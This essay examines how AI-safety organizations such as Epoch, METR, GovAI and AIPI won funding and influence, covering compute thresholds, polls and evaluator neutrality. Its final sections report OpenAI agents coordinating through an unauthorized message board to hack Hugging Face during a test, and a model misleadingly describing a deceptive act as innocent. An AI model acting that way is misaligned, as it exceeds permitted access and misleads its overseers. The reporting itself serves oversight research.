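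The donors in the Audacious Project include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. In the same year, they supported a school meals charity, a foundation that protects the Great Barrier Reef and an Argentine forensic anthropology team. Donors choosing among such different causes can't be expected to have a view on how hard alignment is. But they can easily see why someone should find out whether an AI system is dangerous, and RAND's long record may have reassured them that the work would be competent. A request for the same sum to study the whole transition to advanced AI would have been much harder to explain.

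METR's *Why donate?* gives another reason for the group to appeal to outsiders. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, who include many of the people best able to judge its tests, so it depends more on donors who know less about such tests.

The Audacious Project's funding is the best example of a specialist benefiting from being easy to understand. But the money came two years after ARC Evals started, so it can't be why ARC Evals began or how it survived its early years. There is no sign that these donors would otherwise have supported a generalist strategy group. Their money was new to the field, so it helped a specialist without taking anything from FHI or GovAI.

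More recent grants do not show the field's funders turning away from broader groups. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, records a grant to Epoch of $4.1 million over two years, made in February 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. GovAI received $3.4 million from Open Philanthropy in the same month. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million, so GovAI got at least $6.2 million in the first half of the year. Part of that was for training, and it is easier for a donor to count a training programme's graduates than to judge a theory.

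Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also supported both kinds of organization in 2025. He gave METR $120,000 outright and pledged another $428,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. For GovAI, Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists $60,000 outright and $696,000 in matching funds. Including matching funds, GovAI's total was $756,000 and METR's was $548,000, though METR received more outright.

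In a 2024 statement that Open Philanthropy shared on the EA Forum, Good Ventures said it planned to keep increasing its grants in most of its existing areas, leave a few smaller ones, and by default not enter new causes in the near term. This could reduce the demand for macrostrategy, because a funder that isn't looking for new causes has less use for research on which causes to choose, even if it can judge that research easily.

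## Policymakers and numbers they could cite

Officials, like donors from outside the field, often have to judge AI research without being experts in it, but they also have to defend their decisions to people who want to overturn them. A grantmaker who trusts a strategist's judgement may answer to one or two donors, while an official who requires one company, but not another, to report on its models has to explain why to both companies, to legislators and perhaps to a court. A number helps because the official can write it into a rule and cite it when someone complains.

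Single-service organizations may have done well after ChatGPT came out because they produced work that governments could cite as they "scrambled to catch up", in the words of TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023). Epoch, ARC Evals and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) all had such work. This explanation holds only if officials actually used it.

### Why distrusted officials like numbers

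In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that much of the pressure on governments to adopt quantitative methods came from politics, rather than from the methods' success in the natural sciences. Numbers appeal most to unelected officials who fear that critics will call their decisions arbitrary or biased. An official is harder to blame if anyone following the same rules would have reached the same answer. On his UCLA faculty page, Porter describes quantitative objectivity as a kind of standardization that uses rules to "confine and tame the personal and subjective".

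*In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, retells some of its cases. The US Army Corps of Engineers was an early user of cost-benefit analysis for navigation and flood-control projects. It needed a reputation for impartiality, but it also had to get along with Congress. When a powerful opponent such as the railways objected to a project, the two sides argued more about whose experts to believe than about the details of the calculations. During the New Deal, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation produced rival analyses to suit their own missions, and their dispute led to increasingly elaborate standard methods.

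Experts who already have people's trust can do without such methods. Victorian actuaries fought off the British government's attempts to standardize insurers' accounts, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public. High-energy physicists rely heavily on knowing which of their colleagues are careful. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, who ranked grants by judgement because they didn't trust their own calculations, were more like the physicists.

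Civil servants who had to regulate AI in 2023 were in a position closer to that of the Corps. The companies knew far more about the technology, and governments had few technical staff of their own. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical work in AI governance, urged governments to fix this shortage. Besides protecting policymakers from criticism, a number can make clear which companies a rule covers. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that a qualitative test with several parts would leave companies too unsure whether they were covered, which would discourage innovation.

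Porter's argument fits elected politicians less well, since they already have a mandate. They have a simpler reason to read polls, which is to win the next election.

### Where the American threshold came from

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out the order's two definitions of these models. One was a verbal description, which covered models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. Officials could easily disagree about whether a model met this description, and they couldn't apply it with confidence to a model that didn't exist yet.

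Under the other definition, a company had to report a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. In a short post, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told developers who crossed the threshold to expect "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

The larger figure had appeared almost four months earlier in a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed special rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. An appendix on how a regulator might identify such models in advance suggests one simple approach, which is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". Anderljung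 and colleagues didn't derive the figure, and they wrote that they had no definite recommendation.

The order's wording is also close to theirs. Both documents list capabilities that would make a model dangerous.

| Danger | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons | Making it much easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" them, or radiological or nuclear ones |
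| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Persuasive material tailored to individuals | Not in the list |

The last phrase about control is too similar to be a coincidence. White House staff may have read the paper, or both documents may have drawn on an earlier text, but the paper is a much more likely source than anything Epoch published.

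None of the paper's 24 authors gave Epoch as an affiliation, while four gave GovAI. The closest link is Lennart Heim, of both Epoch and GovAI, who was one of 34 people thanked for feedback. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* claims a "direct impact on government policies", but says of the American order only that Epoch analysed it after it came out. (Epoch found one protein model above the biological threshold, and some ambiguity about models with mixed training data.) The report also asks for donations, so it would probably have mentioned any help Epoch gave in choosing the number. On this evidence, Epoch did not influence the American threshold, except perhaps through Heim.

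People outside the AI companies still needed data like Epoch's to tell how many models the order's threshold covered. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but an outside estimate repeated in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) puts it at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold was about 4.5 times that amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a developer that kept to the trend would cross the threshold with a model about a year newer than GPT-4.

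President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, less than 15 months after it was issued. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which began as an example in an appendix, still became the usual figure to cite. A later American framework, meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, also proposed requirements for models above that threshold, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as a standard for extra scrutiny.

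### Arguments over the threshold

Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons to use compute. It is simple and objective, a developer can calculate it before training starts, and any developer that can afford that much can probably also afford to comply. Their main worry was that algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found algorithmic progress in language models to be equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match one trained 27 months earlier with eight times as much, 10²⁶ FLOP, but the rule would not cover it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula.

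The order's critics attacked the figure. In *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story published by KSL, the computer scientist Sara Hooker says there is "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk. Hooker had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, though that paper noted that its authors did not all endorse every claim. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because small models were improving and a widely used model could do more harm than a large experimental one.

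Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and had campaigned for a Californian bill with the same threshold, replied that the number was "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that it didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought that was a poor reason to do nothing. This defence is reasonable if officials use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, but much weaker if they treat every model below it as safe.

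The same story gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which shows how easily people can misunderstand a number they quote. The order counted the total operations in a whole training run. Reaching that speed would take more than 300 billion chips of the kind in the earlier example, each doing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

As with the Corps of Engineers, the number let people argue about FLOP instead of about whether advanced AI was dangerous, but it did not end the argument.

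### The European threshold and Epoch's part in it

The EU set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", and so might pose a systemic risk. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold if they have an equivalent impact.

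Epoch had a plausible route to influence here through the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Epoch said in its report for 2023 that it supported the JRC's work through consultations and collaborations. The JRC had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began its technical study of the rules for general-purpose models after the threshold was settled and negotiators had reached their final agreement in December 2023.

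A later report for the JRC also makes it unlikely that Epoch supplied the number. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele, Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch wrote that legislators had "likely" set the threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time. If Heim or Sevilla had helped choose it, they would hardly have needed to guess at its purpose, although they may have been cautious about describing private discussions.

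Epoch's influence on how the law works in practice is easier to document. A European Commission Q&A page cites Epoch for the estimate that reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A chip with a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 23 million hours, which would cost $46 million at an assumed $2 an hour. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), Erben and colleagues wrote their report as members of a pool of 15 outside experts, whose work fed into the Commission's guidelines for developers.

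Later data showed how quickly the compute thresholds were becoming outdated. By Epoch's count, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and two with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that by the end of 2028, about 165 models would exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (90% confidence interval: 103 to 306) and 81 would exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

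It isn't clear that the threshold should be raised. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 that many models were probably above it, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only so many. They also warned that compute had become a worse guide to capability, because developers now gain more from training after the main run and from letting models reason longer before answering.

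A number written into law is harder to change than one published on a website. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

### What governments did with tests

Test results are harder to write into a rule than training compute. A company can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but nobody can test a model until at least part of it exists. A model may also fail a task only because the testers didn't try hard enough. In 2023, governments mostly asked for tests without saying what score a model should get.

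In July 2023, the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had voluntarily committed to having people inside and outside the company test their models before release. The commitments listed priorities for testers, including whether a model could copy itself. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for that ability months before, which suggests that its way of describing the danger had reached officials. But the commitments set no pass mark, didn't require companies to use ARC Evals, and couldn't be enforced.

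The British government went further by working with ARC Evals directly. In 2023 it set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose first progress report, in September, named ARC Evals among the outside organizations helping it assess risks before the AI Safety Summit in November. The government needed expertise quickly and could borrow it from a small nonprofit, much as it borrowed staff from GovAI. Around the time of the summit, it turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute with its own testers. Government demand can therefore help a specialist organization at first and later create a competitor for the same staff.

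In the United States, the specialists' contact with officials mostly took the form of advice. METR's list of updates includes responses to five American government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025. In one, from October 2024, METR commented on a Commerce Department proposal about what developers of advanced models should report. It made suggestions on security and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways a model could do harm. The responses are evidence that METR wanted to influence policy, but not that anyone took its advice. Writing them required judgement about policy as well as skill at testing.

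The European law combines both kinds of number, using compute to decide which models receive extra attention and test results to help decide what happens next. Whoever came up with this arrangement, governments that adopt it will need people like Epoch's and METR's staff for as long as they keep it.

### One poll and its wording

AIPI surveyed 1,001 voters in July 2023 and reported that 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. AI Impacts later listed the wording of this and other polls on its blog. The 72% had chosen the statement "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence". The alternative was that "we should more quickly develop and deploy" it, which AI Impacts lists at 12% rather than the 8% AIPI reported.

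The 8% in AIPI's announcement may have come from a different question. AI Impacts lists one in which, after reading brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The difference between 8% and 12% hardly affects the conclusion. The announcement was careless elsewhere too, giving the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

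The choice of answers offered affects the results much more. AIPI's question had no option for carrying on at the current speed. The research company Public First included one, and 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. When Ipsos asked whether unchecked development or regulation that slowed it down was the bigger risk, 75% chose unchecked development. In a Data for Progress poll, 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing down and 35% with one against.

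A legislator could fairly conclude from all these polls that few Americans wanted faster progress, but not that 72% wanted a slowdown, because more than half of that support may disappear when people can choose to leave things as they are. The AI Policy Institute's next poll, reported in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, used another forced choice. In it, 71% agreed that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% took the opposite view. These add up to 100%, so the result doesn't show how many voters were undecided. On whether companies should openly release powerful models, 47% were opposed, 23% were in favour and 30% took neither side.

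AIPI said openly that it wanted to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it got the press attention this required. The Hill reported that 56% of voters supported a federal agency for AI, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* led with the 62% who were mainly concerned. IAPP's *Poll* (2023), a short item for privacy professionals, took its percentages from another news site and didn't discuss the wording. These reports reached people who work on policy, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed any lawmaker's position.

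Officials could learn what the public thought about AI before AIPI began polling. Rethink Priorities, which housed one of the main generalist teams, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 about regulation, extinction risk and a pause on some AI research. It weighted the results to represent the whole population and asked about some of the same subjects as earlier polls by YouGov and others to check their findings. AIPI's advantage was that it polled repeatedly and took the results to politicians and the press.

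### Demand before and after ChatGPT

Officials' demand for facts about AI grew quickly in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 25 AI-related regulations in the United States that year, 56.3% more than the year before. Epoch's report for 2023 describes a "surge of interest in AI policy". This demand may help explain why Epoch planned to expand to the equivalent of 14 to 16 full-time staff, and why ARC Evals found governments receptive. However, only one of the three specialists, AIPI, started after the surge began.

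There was some demand before then. Stanford HAI's percentage implies 16 regulations in 2022, compared with one in 2016, and the EU had been working on its AI Act for years. Epoch's founders may have anticipated the later demand and started the organization to meet it. But in that case, their own view of AI's future explains the decision better than any request from an official does.

### What generalists gave policymakers in 2023

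Officials' interest in *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests they wanted more than measurements, since the paper is mostly an argument about what makes advanced models hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely used. Models can also spread quickly through theft, open release or imitation, after which it may be too late to add safeguards.

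From these three problems, Anderljung and colleagues concluded that a government would need a process for setting safety standards, a way to find out what developers were doing, and a means of making them comply, possibly including licences. They suggested that developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it, have outside experts check it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. Biden's order addressed the need to find out what developers were doing. Experts told TIME that he had reached the limits of his powers, so stronger rules would need a law from Congress.

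This paper is the kind of strategy research that Muehlhauser had found so hard to fund. It starts from a view of how things could go wrong and ends with intermediate goals that a government can pursue. GovAI had turned towards such work only about a year earlier, and the paper is some evidence that the turn was worthwhile.

GovAI can't take all the credit, because the authors also came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities, and company staff may have helped the paper get policymakers' attention. Their involvement is also a reason for caution. The paper warned that industry's expertise could bias regulation in its favour, and companies could fairly easily accept a threshold that no known model had reached.

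The paper also weakens the idea that officials turned to specialists because generalists had given them nothing to cite. Generalists and their co-authors produced the most influential number in American AI policy that year. Adopting their proposals would also require someone to track training compute and someone to test models, so the paper increased demand for specialists' work.

### Time horizons and a warning from METR

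METR's best-known number came later and is easier to cite than its early test results. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person takes. METR gives models many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified version, the chance that a model completes a task is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *t* ÷ *h*)

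where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. A model with a horizon of four hours would complete half of all four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 25% of twelve-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be one hour. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same company.

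Government researchers now use these figures. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the renamed successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gave 4.2 months as the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon. METR's own January table gave doubling times for the 50% horizon of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. If they continued for one year, these trends would make horizons about 7, 17 and 3.6 times as long, respectively. All three rates are defensible summaries of METR's data, and an official who quotes only one can make the next year look alarming or fairly manageable.

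The figures have also become less reliable as models have improved. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, just as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours". In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and said that its horizon figures for the model were not robust.

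The simplified formula shows why this happens. Suppose a test's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and there are 20 of them. A model that completes 12 has an estimated horizon of 24 hours. If it completes 15, the estimate doubles to 48 hours, and a few flawed tasks or lucky attempts could easily account for those three extra completions. To fix this, METR would need many longer tasks and would have to find out how long skilled people take to do them, which is slow and expensive.

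Officials can still see a headline figure without METR's warnings. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during an evaluation and how to anticipate such incidents. The senators wanted to know what had gone wrong and what might happen next, and a time horizon provides only part of that information.

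## Credibility from apparent neutrality

Senators who want to slow AI down and senators who want the United States to build it faster can both quote METR's time horizons, because accepting the figures doesn't commit them to a policy. Similarly, a reader of Epoch's compute figures only has to believe that Epoch estimated them competently. A strategy group asks its readers to accept much more. To agree that governments should license advanced models, for example, a reader has to believe that such models could endanger the public, that companies won't deal with the danger themselves, that a regulator would do better, and that the extra safety is worth the loss of competition. If a reader has an 80% chance of accepting each step, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

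People with different views used the same measurement from METR's 2026 work at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had been a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, while his company kept building models and prepared to go public. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the same estimate as a sign that time was running out and pointed out that the companies could choose to stop.

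### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. An honest broker describes the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers factual questions such as which places are open late. A pure scientist explains nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor eats.

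The generalist groups came closest to what Pielke calls honest brokering, which requires knowing the policy options and explaining how they differ. IAPS did this when it compared nine views of the transition to powerful AI and asked which policies would be useful under each. Publishing a dataset of training compute isn't honest brokering in this sense, because the dataset contains no policy options.

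Epoch is more like a science arbiter. It might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover, and point out that the threshold must rise if the number is to stay small, but it won't recommend a threshold. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an issue advocate, and said so when it launched. METR measures things and also gives advice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep records of their AI agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases thoroughly, ideally using independent researchers. METR may well be right, but it is also one of the few organizations that could carry out such an investigation.

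Epoch AI and METR mostly choose their own research questions instead of answering ones that others bring to them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* acknowledges "an opinionated view on what questions are most important". METR says it does its research because humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Choosing to test whether a model can copy itself, and not whether it discriminates against job applicants, is a judgement about which danger deserves attention. The results can be accurate and still draw officials towards that danger. Pielke warned about experts who advance a political case while claiming to report only the science. That criticism applies less to METR because it states its concern openly.

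The later careers of Epoch's staff give some support to its claim that it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) recounts that one co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which creates data to help AI automate people's jobs.

### Rules about money and advice

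Organizations described as "independent" have published quite different rules. Epoch takes paid work from AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidize its clients, and it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares because it expects them to gain value in the situations where its work matters most.

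METR takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, but the companies give it tokens and access to their models. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that refusing their money puts METR at a disadvantage when it competes with them for staff, which it has to do because it must judge increasingly complicated arguments about how they train and safeguard their models. IAPS accepts no money from any for-profit organization.

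| Organization | Money from AI companies | Other ties it discloses | Makes policy recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes, for commissioned work | Owns semiconductor and AI shares | No |
| METR | No | Free tokens and model access; a small contract with the European AI Office | Yes |
| IAPS | No | Answers to Rethink Priorities' board | Yes |

IAPS has a stricter rule on company money than Epoch, so financial independence can't have set single-service organizations apart. An organization could also give advice and still win officials' trust. GovAI, which is also independent, lent staff to the British government and helped write the paper behind the American compute threshold. Epoch is the only organization in the table that declines to make recommendations, so the argument from neutrality fits it best.

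Even for Epoch, the neutrality argument explains its later growth better than its beginnings. Epoch set out in 2022 to support AI strategy, with money and advice from Open Philanthropy, whose strategists did not need an outside group with no opinions. In June 2025, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, explained at length why it was not a policy think tank.

### Did neutrality open doors?

The early evidence suggests that ARC Evals owed its credibility mostly to expertise and personal contacts. OpenAI described the access it gave ARC to GPT-4 as part of its "expert red teaming efforts", which called for skilled testers, whatever their views on policy. Barnes had worked at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who advised her project, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that either company did ARC Evals a favour, but both had reasons besides neutrality to trust it.

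Epoch's clients are better evidence that it was seen as neutral, because they include competing AI companies, the British government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch might have lost some of that work if it had a reputation for taking sides. But the client list doesn't show why each client hired Epoch, and ordinary consultancies also work for competing clients.

By 2026, statements about METR's independence were more direct. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that METR provided "an independent, external view" of progress inside Anthropic. Scripps News called METR an "independent monitoring group" and said that it relied on donations and took no compensation for its work. Both the company and the news outlet treated METR's independence as a reason to take its findings seriously. Because these statements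 came about four years after Barnes started the project, they show that a reputation for independence helped METR by then, but not that it helped the project get started.

### How much an outsider can check

Outsiders need to take less on trust with Epoch's compute estimates than with METR's tests of unreleased models. Anyone who doubts Epoch's figure for GPT-3 can recalculate it from the published parameter and token counts. Repeating a test of an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, and two careful teams could still get different results if they had different versions of the model or different freedom to retrain it.

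AIPI, which wanted an AI slowdown, chose the questions that YouGov put to voters. YouGov's reputation can reassure readers that real people answered, but not that the questions were fair. A sceptic can pay for another survey with different wording, and the apparent support for a slowdown did change when other pollsters asked their own questions.

Epoch gave up some of the advantage of an open dataset when it built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Such problems have to stay mostly secret, because a model trained on them may memorize the answers. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust whoever holds the problems.

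In January 2025, critics objected that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch said that it should have been more open and that its contract would have allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

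Epoch's first reply, in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, was more reassuring than the facts justified. It mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and a set of problems OpenAI had not seen, which Epoch could use to check results itself. The fuller statement explained that this set was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the questions, though not the solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, was franker. He believed that OpenAI had reported its results accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" without its own test.

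Epoch had let OpenAI own a benchmark that would be used to test OpenAI's own models, and had kept the arrangement from people who would have wanted to know. This is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but in June 2025 Epoch accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' scores. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and name the funders from the start.

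The dispute doesn't seem to have driven clients away. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European AI Office all appear in Epoch's list of work for 2026, and two of OpenAI's three entries are for FrontierMath projects. The admission and the new rules may have repaired the damage, or clients may have cared more about the quality of the problems than about who had paid for them.

### A shared funder

An organization can also lose credibility because of who pays for it. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy paid for policy staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer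 relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Four days after the Politico article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that the network was wielding influence "covertly". Coverage continued in 2025 with the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The critics Politico cited made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and lost privacy, and that licensing would protect the biggest companies from competition. Others objected to Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board.

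Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the organization. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, though several experts disagreed. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy and didn't select people for their views on long-term risk. This partly conflicts with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although they need not hold any particular worldview.

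The think tanks had all drawn suspicion despite their official neutrality, and their replies were much like Epoch's rules. The Center for a New American Security said it took no institutional positions on policy, and Georgetown's CSET said it had complete discretion over its research. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, but one of its researchers had sent a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked people not to put it online. RAND said the proposal wasn't final.

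Open Philanthropy had also funded Epoch and ARC, so the complaint about its money applies to them as much as to GovAI. If that money discredited an organization in officials' eyes, it should have hurt both generalist and single-service groups, but there is little sign that it badly hurt either. President Biden signed his executive order 17 days after Politico's article, with a compute threshold that Open Philanthropy's grantees had helped to popularize. The order was probably close to finished when the article appeared, but the British government was also working with both GovAI and ARC Evals that autumn. Zwetsloot's explanation for the fellowships may account for much of this tolerance. Washington had too few people with technical knowledge, so offices took help where they could find it.

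### METR and auditing

A reputation for neutrality can also lead people to credit an organization with work it hasn't done. On 30 May 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* because some people thought it audited AI companies or planned to. METR wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its tests of those models were informal pilots or research collaborations, under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. No one had formally committed to using the results in release decisions, and METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

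METR explained that its main aim was to develop testing methods that others could use, including governments and the companies' own staff. It was interested in becoming an outside evaluator but would have been happy for someone else to do the job. The correction was to METR's credit, since the misunderstanding made it look more important than it was. It also means that much of the reassurance people drew from the 2023 tests had little basis, because a company could mention that a respected outsider had examined its model, while the outsider had no power to object in public.

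In May 2026, METR publicly criticized a risk report from Anthropic, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that METR considered too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Anthropic gave METR much greater access later that year, so in this case public criticism did not lead the company to shut the evaluator out.

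### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarized the findings. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. The opening also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

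LessWrong readers still argued about whether the investigation should be called independent. The comments on *Brief independent investigation* point out that OpenAI chose the dates and the list of questions. The investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, which even OpenAI's own researchers could not access. They had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the agents' transcripts, although a model from that family had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, GPT-5.6 misleadingly made a deceptive act sound innocent. OpenAI also supplied the computing, which would have cost an ordinary customer about $400,000.

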